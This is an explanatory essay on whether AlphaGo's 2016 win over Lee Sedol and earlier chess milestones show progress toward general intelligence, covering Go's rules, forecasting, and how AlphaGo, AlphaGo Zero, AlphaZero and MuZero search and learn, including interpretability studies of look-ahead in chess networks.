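# Whether game-playing milestones such as AlphaGo show progress toward general intelligence, and whether planning matters more than robotics

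## The 2016 match and the two questions it raised

AlphaGo is a computer program built by DeepMind, a London artificial intelligence (AI) company that Google bought in 2014, to play Go, a board game invented in China more than 2,500 years ago. Between 9 and 15 March 2016, in a hotel in Seoul, it played five games against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles, and won four. The result revived two arguments about AI. The first is about whether mastering a game is progress toward machines that can plan and think in general. The second is about whether planning matters more than robotics. AlphaGo had no arm, so Aja Huang of DeepMind sat opposite Lee and carried the moves to and from the physical board, as the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* (2016) records.

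Lee had expected to win 5–0, or 4–1 at worst. His confidence came from the games AlphaGo had played in October 2015 against Fan Hui, the European champion. Fan lost all five, but he ranked far below Lee, and the version of AlphaGo that Lee played in Seoul was much stronger than the one Fan had faced. Google said in a post after the last game that the score in Seoul had surprised AlphaGo's makers too.

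The most famous moment came about an hour into the second game, when AlphaGo played move 37 in a largely open area on the right-hand side of the board, diagonally next to one of Lee's stones. Commentators thought it was a mistake. The Loop's *The sadness and beauty of watching Google’s AI play Go* (2016) reprints a passage in which Fan, who was watching, told a Wired reporter that it was "not a human move". He then kept calling it beautiful. Lee took 15 minutes to reply, according to ITPro's *‘A definitive preview of the AI era’*. Google put the chance of a human playing there at 1 in 10,000. DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis recalled on the tenth anniversary that, about a hundred moves later, the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. AlphaGo won the game. It had begun its training by imitating human games, so a strong move that almost no human would make is evidence that it had gone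 beyond imitation.

Lee won the fourth game with an unlikely move of his own. AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half. On move 78, Lee placed a stone in the middle of the board, where the program had estimated almost no chance that he would play. Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016) cites commentators who called AlphaGo's reply on move 79 an error. The program made more odd moves and resigned after move 180. It won the fifth game, which was close and lasted 280 moves.

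### Go, and the ten-year forecast

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing a stone on one of the 361 points where the lines of a 19-by-19 grid cross. Stones never move once placed, and a stone leaves the board only if the opponent captures it by occupying every empty point next to it or next to the string of connected stones it belongs to. Each player tries to surround empty points, which count as territory. The players stop when neither sees anything left to gain, then count their points. In a beginner's example from the British Go Association (2022), Black has surrounded 15 points and captured one stone, for a total of 16, and White has 17, so White wins by one. The Seoul match used Chinese rules, which count a little differently, and gave White 7.5 points to compensate for moving second.

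These few rules produce an enormous game. A player has about 250 moves to choose from at each turn, and a typical game lasts about 150 moves, by the figures in Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master*. Two moves already allow 250 × 250 = 62,500 continuations, four moves allow nearly four billion, and a whole game allows about 250¹⁵⁰, or 10³⁶⁰. The same sum for chess, with 35 choices over 80 moves, gives about 10¹²³. (Another common figure for Go, 10¹⁷⁰, counts positions on the board. It is smaller because many different orders of play lead to the same position.)

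Experts thought Go was out of reach partly because nobody knew how to write good enough rules for scoring its positions. Chess, like Go, has far too many positions for any computer to examine in full, but IBM's chess machine Deep Blue still beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. It looked at 200 million positions a second and scored them by rules that its programmers had written. Go players talk about "light" and "heavy" groups of stones, or about the latent possibilities in a corner, and programmers could not turn such judgements into code. After decades of work, the best Go programs played like good amateurs.

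Silver and Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo*, announced the win over Fan and wrote that experts had predicted at least another ten years before a computer beat an elite professional. Victoria Krakovna, an AI researcher, similarly told Conn (2016), in *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?*, that many experts had not expected it within the decade. Both were reporting a general expectation, and neither cited a survey. The individual guesses on record are more tentative than these accounts suggest. Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs of the time, said in 2014 that it would take perhaps ten years, and added that he did not like making predictions. Feng-Hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's chief engineer, had given a similar estimate in 2007, so the win came roughly when he expected.

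### The words both arguments use

A neural network is a program made of layers of simple units with adjustable connections between them. Training changes the strength of the connections until the outputs are close to the right ones. Phones, for example, use neural networks to find pictures of dogs in a photo album. AlphaGo used neural networks to judge moves and positions, and combined them with a search through possible continuations.

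AlphaGo trained first on human games and then by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which behaviour that earns reward becomes more likely. It was rewarded for winning games against copies of itself. This method, called self-play, gave it harder opponents as it improved.

Planning means working out what actions would lead to before choosing one. A shopper who picks up the ice cream last so that it won't melt is doing a simple form of it. General intelligence is the much broader ability to learn and perform well across a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. A new employee in a small office needs it in the first week to learn strange accounts software and deal with an angry customer on the phone. From its founding in 2010, DeepMind's stated aim was to build a machine with this ability, which researchers call artificial general intelligence, or AGI.

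Manipulation means grasping, moving and using physical objects, as in buttoning a shirt or pulling a key out of a full bag. Whether it belongs to general intelligence depends partly on the wording of the definition. After the match, Google described AGI as a machine that can learn to perform the full range of intellectual tasks a human can. On a natural reading, the word "intellectual" excludes tasks like buttoning a shirt.

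### Two questions, four positions

The first question is whether a milestone like AlphaGo's win, meaning a single publicised success at one fixed task, shows progress toward planning and thinking in general or only toward better Go. DeepMind itself gave a mixed answer. Google wrote in its post that the methods were general-purpose and that it hoped to apply them elsewhere, but it also called the win one small though significant step, with a long way still to go.

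The second question is whether physical skill is an important part of the goal or a side issue that engineers could deal with separately. A machine could, in principle, plan and reason as well as any person and still be unable to pick up a Go stone. Manuela Veloso, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, said in Nautilus' *The Unexpected Humanity of Robot Soccer* that she would have required the machine to move its own pieces. Her objection was to what the match left out, so it would stand even if AlphaGo's planning were a great advance.

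The two questions are separate, and all four combinations of answers make sense. A view about whether AlphaGo's win showed progress toward general intelligence does not settle whether that goal includes controlling a body. People often confuse the questions and assume that anyone impressed by AlphaGo must think bodies are unimportant.

Someone can believe both that the win was real progress and that hands matter little to general intelligence. A software researcher might, for example, expect AlphaGo's methods to extend to law and physics, and call a machine generally intelligent if it could design a vaccine but not hold a pipette. A commenter in *[Link] AlphaGo* (2016), a discussion on the online forum LessWrong that began after Fan's defeat, held at least the first belief, though the comment did not mention hands. The commenter reasoned that the brain uses the same circuitry for vision as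 for most other thought, so a machine that is superhuman at both vision and Go suggests that machines are getting close to being superhuman at everything.

A roboticist might admire AlphaGo just as much and want the same kind of planning to guide a robot arm. This person would see the win as real progress on one part of the problem, with the physical part still to be done. Hassabis (2026) comes close to this view in *From games to biology and beyond*. He expects AlphaGo's search and planning techniques to prove critical for AGI, and he also writes that a truly general AI needs to understand the physical world. But understanding the physical world is a weaker requirement than handling objects in it. He describes a model that takes in video, sound and images as well as text, which could meet his condition without ever touching anything.

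Other people were unimpressed because Go is only a game, and they thought the real difficulty was getting a body to act in the physical world. After Kasparov's defeat in 1997, researchers led by Hiroaki Kitano and Veloso set a target of fielding humanoid robots that could beat the human world champions at football by 2050. Robohub's *Why football, not chess, is the true final frontier* explains that they wanted AI's next challenge to be a physical one in the real world rather than another cerebral game. Anyone who already held this view in 1997 had little reason to change it because of Go.

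The last combination of views gets the least attention. On this view, AlphaGo showed little about general intelligence, and robotics is also beside the point, because the missing abilities are mental. Another commenter in the LessWrong thread listed some of these abilities, none of which requires physical skill. Humans can learn from a single example and cope with a changing environment, and in early 2016 no neural network could do either without heavy engineering for the particular task. Games like Go, on this account, are a small and unusual part of human thinking.

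A third commenter answered the first question with a heavily qualified yes. This commenter thought AlphaGo had shown that neural networks can match people at any well-specified task with enough training data, and that the next hurdle was tasks with less data and vaguer goals. Other commenters doubted even this, because in a field like economics the old data become outdated before anyone can collect enough.

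### Why forecasters care

The LessWrong thread opened with the question of what, if anything, the result signalled about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. On the day of Lee's third loss, experts told the reporter Le Roux that AI was progressing faster than most people had thought (*Rise of the Machines*, 2016). A milestone should change a forecaster's estimate of when general AI will arrive only if it is evidence about general AI and not just about Go.

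It is harder to decide how far to move a forecast for general AI. Suppose that in 2014 a forecaster expected a Go win in 2024 and general AI in 2054, and the win came in 2016. She could conclude that the whole field is eight years ahead of her schedule and move general AI to 2046. Or she could reason that Go took two years instead of ten, so progress is five times as fast as she had believed. The thirty years she had expected between the Go win and general AI would then shrink to six, which gives 2022. She could also decide that Go was easier than it looked and leave 2054 alone. The match is consistent with all three dates, and the choice among them depends on how much she thinks Go has in common with other tasks.

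Most of the surprise came in January 2016, when DeepMind published the result against Fan. That month the AI researcher Bart Selman told Conn that superhuman Go seemed quite likely to be within reach. A forecaster who made a large revision after the January news and another in March would have counted much of the same evidence twice. The March match added evidence of how quickly the program had improved, from beating a European champion to beating Lee in five months.

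Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on the risks of advanced AI, offered the five months as a rough illustration of how AI might later advance in sudden jumps, once a company with a new insight put money and computing power behind it. He wrote the essay, *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016), after the second game and posted it while AlphaGo was winning the third. He also argued in it that human experts could no longer spot the program's mistakes. After AlphaGo lost the fourth game, he added a note saying that the loss had surprised him and at least partly invalidated what he had written. His point about speed still holds, but it is about Go, which he described as much less rich than the real world.

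The second question affects how much progress in planning should change a forecast. If general AI has to include manipulation, it arrives only when machines can both reason and handle objects as well as people. A forecaster who expects the first by 2040 and the second by 2060 should say 2060. If she took AlphaGo as strong evidence about planning and moved the reasoning date from 2040 to 2030, she would still say 2060. A colleague who started with the same two dates but considered manipulation peripheral would change the forecast from 2040 to 2030.

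## How AlphaGo and its successors plan

AlphaGo chose its moves by search, which means examining possible sequences of moves before playing. Search is decades older than AlphaGo and is easiest to follow in a game small enough to diagram.

### Game trees and minimax

Suppose a game is nearly over. Black can play A or B, White then has two possible replies, and the game ends. If Black plays A, Black wins by 8 points or loses by 3, depending on White's reply. If Black plays B, Black wins by 2 or by 1. A diagram with a line for each possible move branches out from the current position, so programmers call it a game tree.

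Black's largest possible win is under A, but White would never choose the reply that allows it, so A is worth −3 to Black. B is worth 1, so Black should play B. This method is called minimax because one player tries to maximise the score and the other tries to minimise it. In a longer game, the program starts from the final positions and works backwards, one turn at a time, to the current position.

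Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, the paper that introduced AlphaGo, write the rule in one line. Let v\*(s) be the true value of position s for the player whose turn it is, and let f(s, a) be the position that follows if that player makes move a. At the end of the game, v\*(s) is simply the result. Before the end,

v\*(s) = max over all legal moves a of −v\*(f(s, a)).

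The minus sign is there because a position that is good for the opponent is equally bad for the player.

To use this rule, a program has to predict the position each move leads to. Whatever it uses to predict this is its model of the environment. In Go, the rules are a perfect model because a move always has the same result and neither player has hidden information.

Minimax would play Go perfectly if a computer could search all of the roughly 10³⁶⁰ possible games. A program can shrink this search in two ways. It can stop after some number of moves and evaluate the position with a value function, which estimates how well the game will turn out from there. It can also ignore moves that look bad by using a policy, a function that gives the probability of choosing each move. Considering five moves per turn instead of 250 cuts the number of ten-move sequences from about 10²⁴ to fewer than ten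 million.

Nobody had written a good value function for Go by hand, so the best Go programs before AlphaGo estimated a position's value with rollouts. The programs played the game out to the end many times with fast, partly random moves and counted the wins. But random opponents miss good replies. If White replied at random in the small game above, A would earn Black 2.5 points on average and B only 1.5, so a program using rollouts would choose A, the losing move.

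### Monte Carlo tree search

The Go programmer Rémi Coulom had published a way around this problem, called Monte Carlo tree search, in 2006. It builds a small part of the game tree through thousands of simulations, using the results so far to choose which moves to explore next. In AlphaGo, each simulation has four steps.

1. **Selection.** The program starts at the current position and follows moves that are already in the tree. At each turn it takes the move with the highest score under a rule given below, and it stops when it reaches the edge of the tree.
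2. **Expansion.** It adds a new position to the tree and stores the policy's probability for every legal move there. To save computing time, AlphaGo did this only after more than 40 simulations had come the same way.
3. **Evaluation.** It estimates who will win from the position it has reached. AlphaGo took the average of two estimates, one from a neural network and the other from a single fast rollout.
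4. **Backing up.** It carries the estimate back along the path to the current position. Every move on the path gets one more visit and a new average value.

The selection rule gives each move a the score

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a)).

Q(a) is the average value of the simulations that have gone through the move, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. An average of 0.2 corresponds to a 60% chance of winning. P(a) is the probability that the policy gives the move, N(a) is the number of visits to it, and N is the total number of visits to all moves from that position. The constant c sets how much the search explores, and AlphaGo used c = 5 against Fan Hui. Everything after the plus sign is a bonus, which is large for moves that have a high probability under the policy but few visits so far.

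Suppose the program is considering three moves after 100 simulations. The square root of 100 is 10, so c × √N is 50.

| Move | Policy's probability | Visits | Average value | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 0.60 | 70 | 0.20 | 50 × 0.60 / 71 = 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Side | 0.30 | 25 | 0.10 | 50 × 0.30 / 26 = 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Centre | 0.10 | 5 | −0.10 | 50 × 0.10 / 6 = 0.83 | 0.73 |

The next simulation tries the centre, although it has the worst average, because five visits are not much evidence. If that simulation returns a value of −0.4, the centre's average drops to −0.15 and its score to about 0.57. The side move then has the highest score and gets the next visit. If the value is +0.8 instead, the centre's average rises to 0.05 and its score to 0.77, and the centre gets the next visit again.

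The program uses the same rule to choose the opponent's moves, but scores them from the opponent's side. This corrects the mistake that random replies cause. In the small game, White's strong reply to A scores well for White, so the search visits it more and more often. Once that reply has had nine of ten visits, A's average has fallen from 2.5 to (8 − 9 × 3) / 10 = −1.9, well below B's. Given enough simulations, the averages approach the minimax values.

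When its search time runs out, AlphaGo plays the most visited move rather than the one with the highest average value, because a rarely visited move can have a high average by luck. It keeps the part of the search tree below the chosen move and continues from there on its next turn.

The rule works poorly when the policy badly underrates a move. If the policy gives a move a probability of 1 in 10,000, Google's figure for a human playing move 37 against Lee Sedol, and c = 5, the bonus for trying it reaches 0.5 only when √N is 1,000, which takes a million simulations. A search can therefore overlook a strong move for a long time. This is one possible reason AlphaGo was unprepared for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game.

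### How AlphaGo got its policy and value function

AlphaGo learned both functions from examples, in three stages.

To train AlphaGo, Silver and colleagues first taught a neural network to predict strong players' moves, using nearly 30 million positions from 160,000 games on an internet Go server. After three weeks of training on 50 graphics processors, the network correctly predicted 57% of moves in positions it had not seen before. The best result from any other group was 44.4%.

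The imitation network had learned to predict human moves, which is not quite the same as learning to win, so the next stage was self-play. A copy of the network played 1.28 million games in a day against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, so that it would not specialise in beating only its latest version. After a win, training made every move the network had played a little more likely, and after a loss a little less likely. This signal is crude because a player can make many good moves in a lost game, but the errors tend to cancel out over a million games.

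The self-play network won more than 80% of its games against the imitation network. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program of the time, even though Pachi ran 100,000 simulations for each move and the network used no search. The paper compares this with the 11% that the best earlier network, trained only by imitation, had won against Pachi. That network came from a previous project, so the jump from 11% to 85% also reflects other improvements. The games against AlphaGo's own imitation network measure the effect of self-play more cleanly.

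The last stage of training produced the value network, which predicts the winner from a board position. Silver's team first trained it on positions from human games, but it memorised the games because successive positions differ by only a stone or two and share the same result. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. The team then generated 30 million self-play games and trained the network on a single position from each. The error was then 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones. The finished network was nearly as accurate as playing a position out many times with the self-play network, and it needed 15,000 times less computation.

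AlphaGo's search worked better with the imitation network as its policy than with the stronger self-play network. The team attributed this to humans considering a varied set of promising moves, while the self-play network concentrates on the one it rates best. A search can reject bad suggestions, but it is slow to find good moves that the policy leaves out. With the imitation network's suggestions and the value network, AlphaGo beat Fan Hui while examining thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

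### What each successor removed

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, which started with random moves and learned entirely from self-play rather than human games. It used no rollouts and had one network for both policy and value.

AlphaGo Zero differed from AlphaGo mainly in using search to train the network, whereas AlphaGo added search after training. Suppose the network gives the centre move a probability of 10%, but after 1,600 simulations, 40% of the search's visits have gone to that move. Training then moves the network's 10% towards 40%. The next search starts from better suggestions and so produces better targets, and the cycle repeats over millions of games. This gives the network a specific correction for each position, whereas AlphaGo's self-play judged every move by the result of the whole game.

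Training reduces the quantity

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖².

v is the network's prediction of the result and z is the actual result, +1 or −1, so the first term penalises wrong predictions. In the middle term, π(a) is the share of search visits that went to move a, and p(a) is the network's probability for that move. The term is smallest when the two match. The last term keeps the network's adjustable numbers, θ, from growing too large, and k is a small constant.

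After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to none. Its makers took this as proof that learning without human examples is feasible even in very hard domains. They also listed what they had still given it: the exact rules, which it used to simulate moves and score finished games; a network with the same grid structure as the board; and the fact that a Go position is equivalent to its rotations and mirror images.

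AlphaZero, which followed within months, removed design choices that suited only Go. It could not rely on rotating the board, for example, because chess pawns move in only one direction. Chess engines had long relied on methods tuned to chess, and *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) points out that they cannot be transferred to other problems without a lot of human work. AlphaZero used one algorithm and one type of network for chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. DeepMind still trained a separate network from scratch for each game, and each network needed that game's rules.

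MuZero, from 2019, searched using a learned model of the environment instead of the game's rules. The model has three parts. The first turns what the program observes into a list of numbers. The second takes such a list and a possible action, and predicts the next list and any immediate reward. The third produces a policy and a value from a list. MuZero ran the same kind of tree search as AlphaZero, but over these lists instead of real board positions. Training did not require the lists to describe the board, only to lead to accurate predictions of rewards, values and good moves.

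MuZero matched AlphaZero's strength in the board games and could also learn video games without being given their rules. During training, it still needed an outside system to run the real games and return the results, and in board games it received a list of the legal moves in the current position.

### Whether the planning is in the search or in the network

All these programs combine a search with a network that suggests moves almost instantly. One interpretation is that the search does the planning and the network supplies intuition. One way to test this is to remove the search and measure how well the program still plays.

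In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues compared their strongest program with its neural network alone, which played its most probable move without searching ahead. The full program had an Elo rating of 5,185, and the network alone had 3,055. On the Elo scale, a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. If the scale holds over a gap this wide, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

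AlphaGo Zero's network was still very strong without looking at any future positions. Its rating came within 90 points of the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Fan Hui, which was rated 3,144 in the same comparison with its search running on 176 graphics processors.

The gap is smaller in chess. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) compared programs with and without search in a tournament, including AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source program that works in the same way. The table shows these two programs' results next to those for Go. The chess ratings can be compared with each other because they come from the same tournament. Each Go program's ratings come from a different tournament, so they can be compared only within the row.

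| Program | Game | Policy network alone | Full program with search | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, 2015 version on one machine | Go | 1,517 | 2,890 | 1,373 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Go | 3,055 | 5,185 | 2,130 |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | Chess | 1,777 | 2,470 | 693 |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 simulations | Chess | 2,292 | 2,858 | 566 |

Search helped every program a great deal. How much it helps depends partly on how much the program searches, and 400 simulations is not many.

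#### Strong chess without search

Ruoss and colleagues tested how well a network could play chess without search. They took ten million human games and had Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. They trained a network to predict these estimates, about 15 billion in all. The network rates each legal move once, and the program plays the one rated highest without examining any replies.

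The largest network reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against humans on the website Lichess, which the team described as grandmaster level. It could not have reached this level by memorising positions, because almost every new chess game soon reaches positions that nobody has played before. But against other programs it had a rating of only 2,299, compared with 2,711 for Stockfish, the program it learned from.

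Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, object to calling these networks "grandmaster" level. The evidence from play against humans comes almost entirely from fast online games, and online ratings run well above those for games played in person. None of these networks has played at the slow pace of serious tournaments, where human players have time to search too. The results seem to support "master" at most.

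Networks have improved since then. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) trained one on the choices that Leela's search had made. When it played its most probable move, it reached 2,374, compared with 2,299 for the 2024 network on the same scale. Evaluating every legal move raised this to 2,466. But the network had its greatest successes when the Leela project combined it with search in a full program. That program won a knockout cup for 32 chess programs, beating Stockfish in the final.

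These networks play without search, but they learned from examples that Stockfish and Leela produced by searching through billions of positions. In this approach, which researchers call amortised planning, the search happens once, in advance, and the network learns to give approximately the same answers with much less computation. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Eric Jang*, the roboticist Eric Jang, who has rebuilt AlphaGo from scratch, said he had always found it mysterious how a ten-layer network could substitute for such a deep search.

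#### Look-ahead inside the Leela network

A network could choose good moves in two broad ways. It might recognise patterns that usually go with good moves, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once. Or it might work out future moves internally, in which case it would be doing some planning itself.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for information about future moves inside Leela's policy network. Each of the network's 15 layers updates a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can see where on the board it stores information. In one puzzle, White gives up a knight on g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then delivers checkmate on h4. A network that looks ahead should have information about h4 while it is still choosing the knight move.

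The team altered the board slightly, in a way that changed Leela's answer, and copied the resulting numbers for one square into the network's calculation for the original board. Copying the numbers for the square of the player's follow-up move (h4 in the example) in one of the middle layers had an average effect large enough to cut the probability of the right first move from 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the 61 squares with no obvious role would have cut it from 50% to only about 37%.

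They also found a connection that often carries information from the square of the follow-up move to the square of the first move. Setting one number in this connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million similar numbers, would reduce a 50% probability to 18% or less in over a tenth of the puzzles. They then trained a small separate model to predict the follow-up move from the network's internal numbers, and it was right 92% of the time.

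This is good evidence that the network looks ahead in some positions, but how often it does so in ordinary games is much less clear. Jenner's team chose puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network failed, and most of them began with a sacrifice. The team also examined only one line of play per puzzle.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, looked for signs of later moves in the network. He found traces of the player's fourth move from the current position, though the signal was weak, and evidence that the network considers more than one line of play. The results varied greatly with the type of position, and in some types the part of the network that mattered most in Jenner's puzzles had little effect.

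Puzzles may also be a poor guide to what makes the network strong. When Miłosz and colleagues trained a Leela network further on puzzles alone, it got better at solving them, but its rating in games fell by roughly 260 points. So internal look-ahead could be important for finding a checkmate but explain only a small part of the network's general strength.

#### When look-ahead finds the move and the network plays another

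Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined which move Leela's network would play if its calculation stopped at an earlier layer. In thousands of puzzles, an earlier layer preferred the winning move and the final layer replaced it with another. The network showed the usual signs of look-ahead in these puzzles, but the right move was often a sacrifice, and the last layers tended to favour safe, quiet play. When the team adjusted the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of a large set of puzzles that it had got wrong in this way.

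*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives an even simpler example. White can checkmate immediately by taking a pawn with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8% and ranked a different capture higher, at 35.8%. A tree search would detect the checkmate the first time it tried the queen move, because the game would be over under the rules.

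In a tree search, the result of following a line directly changes the average for the first move, so enough simulations will outweigh a mistaken initial assessment. Inside the network, look-ahead is one of several influences on the choice of move, and a learned preference that usually works can override it. Sandmann and colleagues found that the full Leela program recovered the winning moves once it had enough simulations.

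A search can also use extra time, whereas Leela's network performs the same fixed number of steps whether a position is easy or hard. Some networks can use extra time too. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Thomas Bush and colleagues studied one that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. It had learned by trial and error, without being given a search procedure or a model of the environment. They found plans inside it for where the boxes would go, and changing those plans changed what it did. The plans seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Extra time also improved the network's play, by 4.7% in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) when it saw the opening position ten times before it had to move.

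A network can learn to do some planning without a separate search program, but in AlphaGo and its successors, the search does most of the planning during a game. It adds hundreds or thousands of rating points and can correct the network's mistakes. The network's contribution is harder to isolate because, in every program since AlphaGo Zero, the network has largely learned what earlier searches discovered.

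### What kind of planning this is

AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero plan by searching forwards from the current position with a perfect model of the game. They simulate one move at a time for each player in turn, mostly exploring moves that the policy recommends or that have done well so far. Where the search tree ends, they estimate the chance of winning from that position. They then play one move, wait for the reply and search again. MuZero does the same with a learned model.

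Each step in such a plan is a single legal move. A human player might decide to secure the left side first and attack in the centre afterwards, then work out the details. The search cannot represent a step like "secure the left side". If AlphaGo plays as though it had such a strategy, the strategy comes from the policy and value networks, which learned in training to favour moves and positions that led to wins. The programmers fix the goal of winning in advance, and the search only looks for moves that serve it.

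## When a milestone counts as evidence: the case of chess

Long before AlphaGo, people argued about what a machine's success at a game would prove, and the game was usually chess. The usual argument is that the best human players need general intelligence to play well, so a machine that plays as well as they do must have some general intelligence too.

As it stands, this doesn't follow. A person needs strong legs to cover 40 kilometres in three hours, but a car can do it without legs. The argument also has to assume that nothing can play chess well without the abilities people use to play it.

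For a long time that assumption looked reasonable. *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011) describes how chess came to stand for intelligence in general. The mathematician Claude Shannon, who published the first article on programming a computer to play chess, wrote in 1950 that people generally believe chess requires thinking. He argued that if a machine played it well, people would have to either admit that machines can think or narrow their idea of thinking.

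Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote an early chess program, went further in 1958. Anyone who built a successful chess machine, they wrote, would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". (Ensmenger credits the sentence to a 1973 paper by Simon and William Chase, but it appeared first in 1958.)

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter turned the assumption into a prediction. He guessed that no program built only for chess would ever be able to beat everyone. He thought a program that strong would have general intelligence, and might refuse a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry.

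### How Deep Blue won

According to Schaeffer and Plaat's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, Deep Blue ran a minimax search on 512 special-purpose chess chips. It could examine 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in the three minutes it normally took over a move. Schaeffer's *A Gamut of Games* (2001) puts Garry Kasparov's rate at two positions a second, or 360 in the same time.

Programmers who wrote a value function like Deep Blue's by hand usually started with the point values that chess players already used: 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. They then added points for advantages such as controlling important squares. If White has given up a rook for a bishop and a pawn, it is a point behind, but better squares for its remaining pieces can make up the difference. IBM hired a grandmaster, Joel Benjamin, to work full-time on Deep Blue's chess knowledge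 from August 1996.

Kasparov had beaten an earlier version of Deep Blue in February 1996, and most experts expected him to score at least four points out of six in the rematch in May 1997. He won the first game, lost the second, and drew the next three. He then lost the sixth in 19 moves after a mistake in the opening, which gave Deep Blue the match by 3.5 to 2.5.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis had given up on Hofstadter's prediction even before the 1997 rematch. *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* pointed out that the 1996 machine could already beat almost anyone, although it could not answer a question as simple as "What is checkmate?" But Davis still thought Hofstadter was right about something deeper, that someone who can step back from a problem has abilities that reach far beyond chess. Kasparov had won in 1996 by stepping back from the games, working out the machine's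 weaknesses and exploiting them. In 1997 he again chose positions that were supposed to trouble computers and lost, but Davis had allowed for that, and his point did not depend on who won.

So the 1997 match refuted the assumption that nothing can play chess well without the abilities people use. It did not refute the rest of the argument. Grandmasters may well need general intelligence to play as they do, and Deep Blue did play as well as a grandmaster.

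McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, rejected another reason many commentators gave for dismissing the machine, that it only searched "blindly" and understood nothing. He argued that any real explanation of intelligence has to break it down into steps that are not intelligent, and that a single neuron has no more insight than a chess chip. Suppose a grandmaster's skill comes mostly from comparing the board with 10,000 positions he has studied. He is unaware of the comparing, so the right position just occurs to him and people call it insight. A computer that did the same would look laborious, because anyone could watch it check all 10,000.

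McDermott was willing to call Deep Blue a little bit intelligent, but he faulted it for being so narrow. It could not discuss the game it had just won or recognise a chess piece, much less pick one up. On this view, a program should be judged by whether its method works on anything else, not by whether it uses search. Deep Blue's method mostly produced better chess. In 2018 Kasparov wrote that a chess app on a phone might be stronger than Deep Blue, but nobody thought the app made the phone more intelligent in general.

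Most people took the second of Shannon's two options and narrowed their idea of thinking. They had reasons for this, though it can look like changing the rules after losing. They had learned that enough search could replace whatever grandmasters do in chess. The demand for breadth was also not new, since Hofstadter had already imagined a program that wanted to talk about poetry.

### Racing fruit flies

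John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", had hoped that chess would teach researchers how thinking works. In the 1960s the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod called chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is cheap to keep and breeds in two weeks. Chess was supposed to help researchers understand thinking, as fruit flies helped geneticists understand heredity, and better chess play was not the goal in itself.

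A month after Deep Blue's win, McCarthy (1997), in *AI as Sport*, complained that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies to race. There would be some science, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies". He named three things human players do that tournament programs did without:

- They consider only a few promising moves. Early programs did this too, but they sometimes threw out good moves, and around 1969 programmers found that examining every move worked better.
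- They reason by analogy. An early Soviet program that had found a move to be bad would skip similar moves in similar positions, unless something had changed to rescue them. Later programs rejected the same moves millions of times over.
- They divide the board into parts, such as the king's side and the queen's side, analyse each part and then consider how the parts affect each other.

McCarthy illustrated the last of these with an imaginary chessboard 8 squares deep and 32 wide. He thought people would play on it almost as well as on a normal board, but the programs of 1997 would face too many possible moves to search deeply.

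McCarthy's 1989 talk *The Fruitfly on the Fly* makes a similar point with an endgame position. White's king has to walk around a chain of pawns to capture one of them. Black's king can't interfere, because it has to stay close enough to stop another white pawn from becoming a queen. A human player sees that Black's exact moves don't matter and treats the whole walk as one step. The programs of 1989 also found the right plan, in three to twenty seconds, but by examining the moves one at a time.

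Ensmenger explains that programmers preferred minimax to the more human methods because it was easy to program and got stronger with every faster computer. This let them show progress each year in a field that often had little to show. After a minimax program won the first computer chess championships in the early 1970s, they almost completely abandoned the alternatives. Ensmenger concludes that computer chess produced few fundamental insights. Hofstadter takes a similar view of Deep Blue in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*. He grants that it plays very good chess but asks "so what?", since he thinks it reveals nothing about how Kasparov understands a chessboard.

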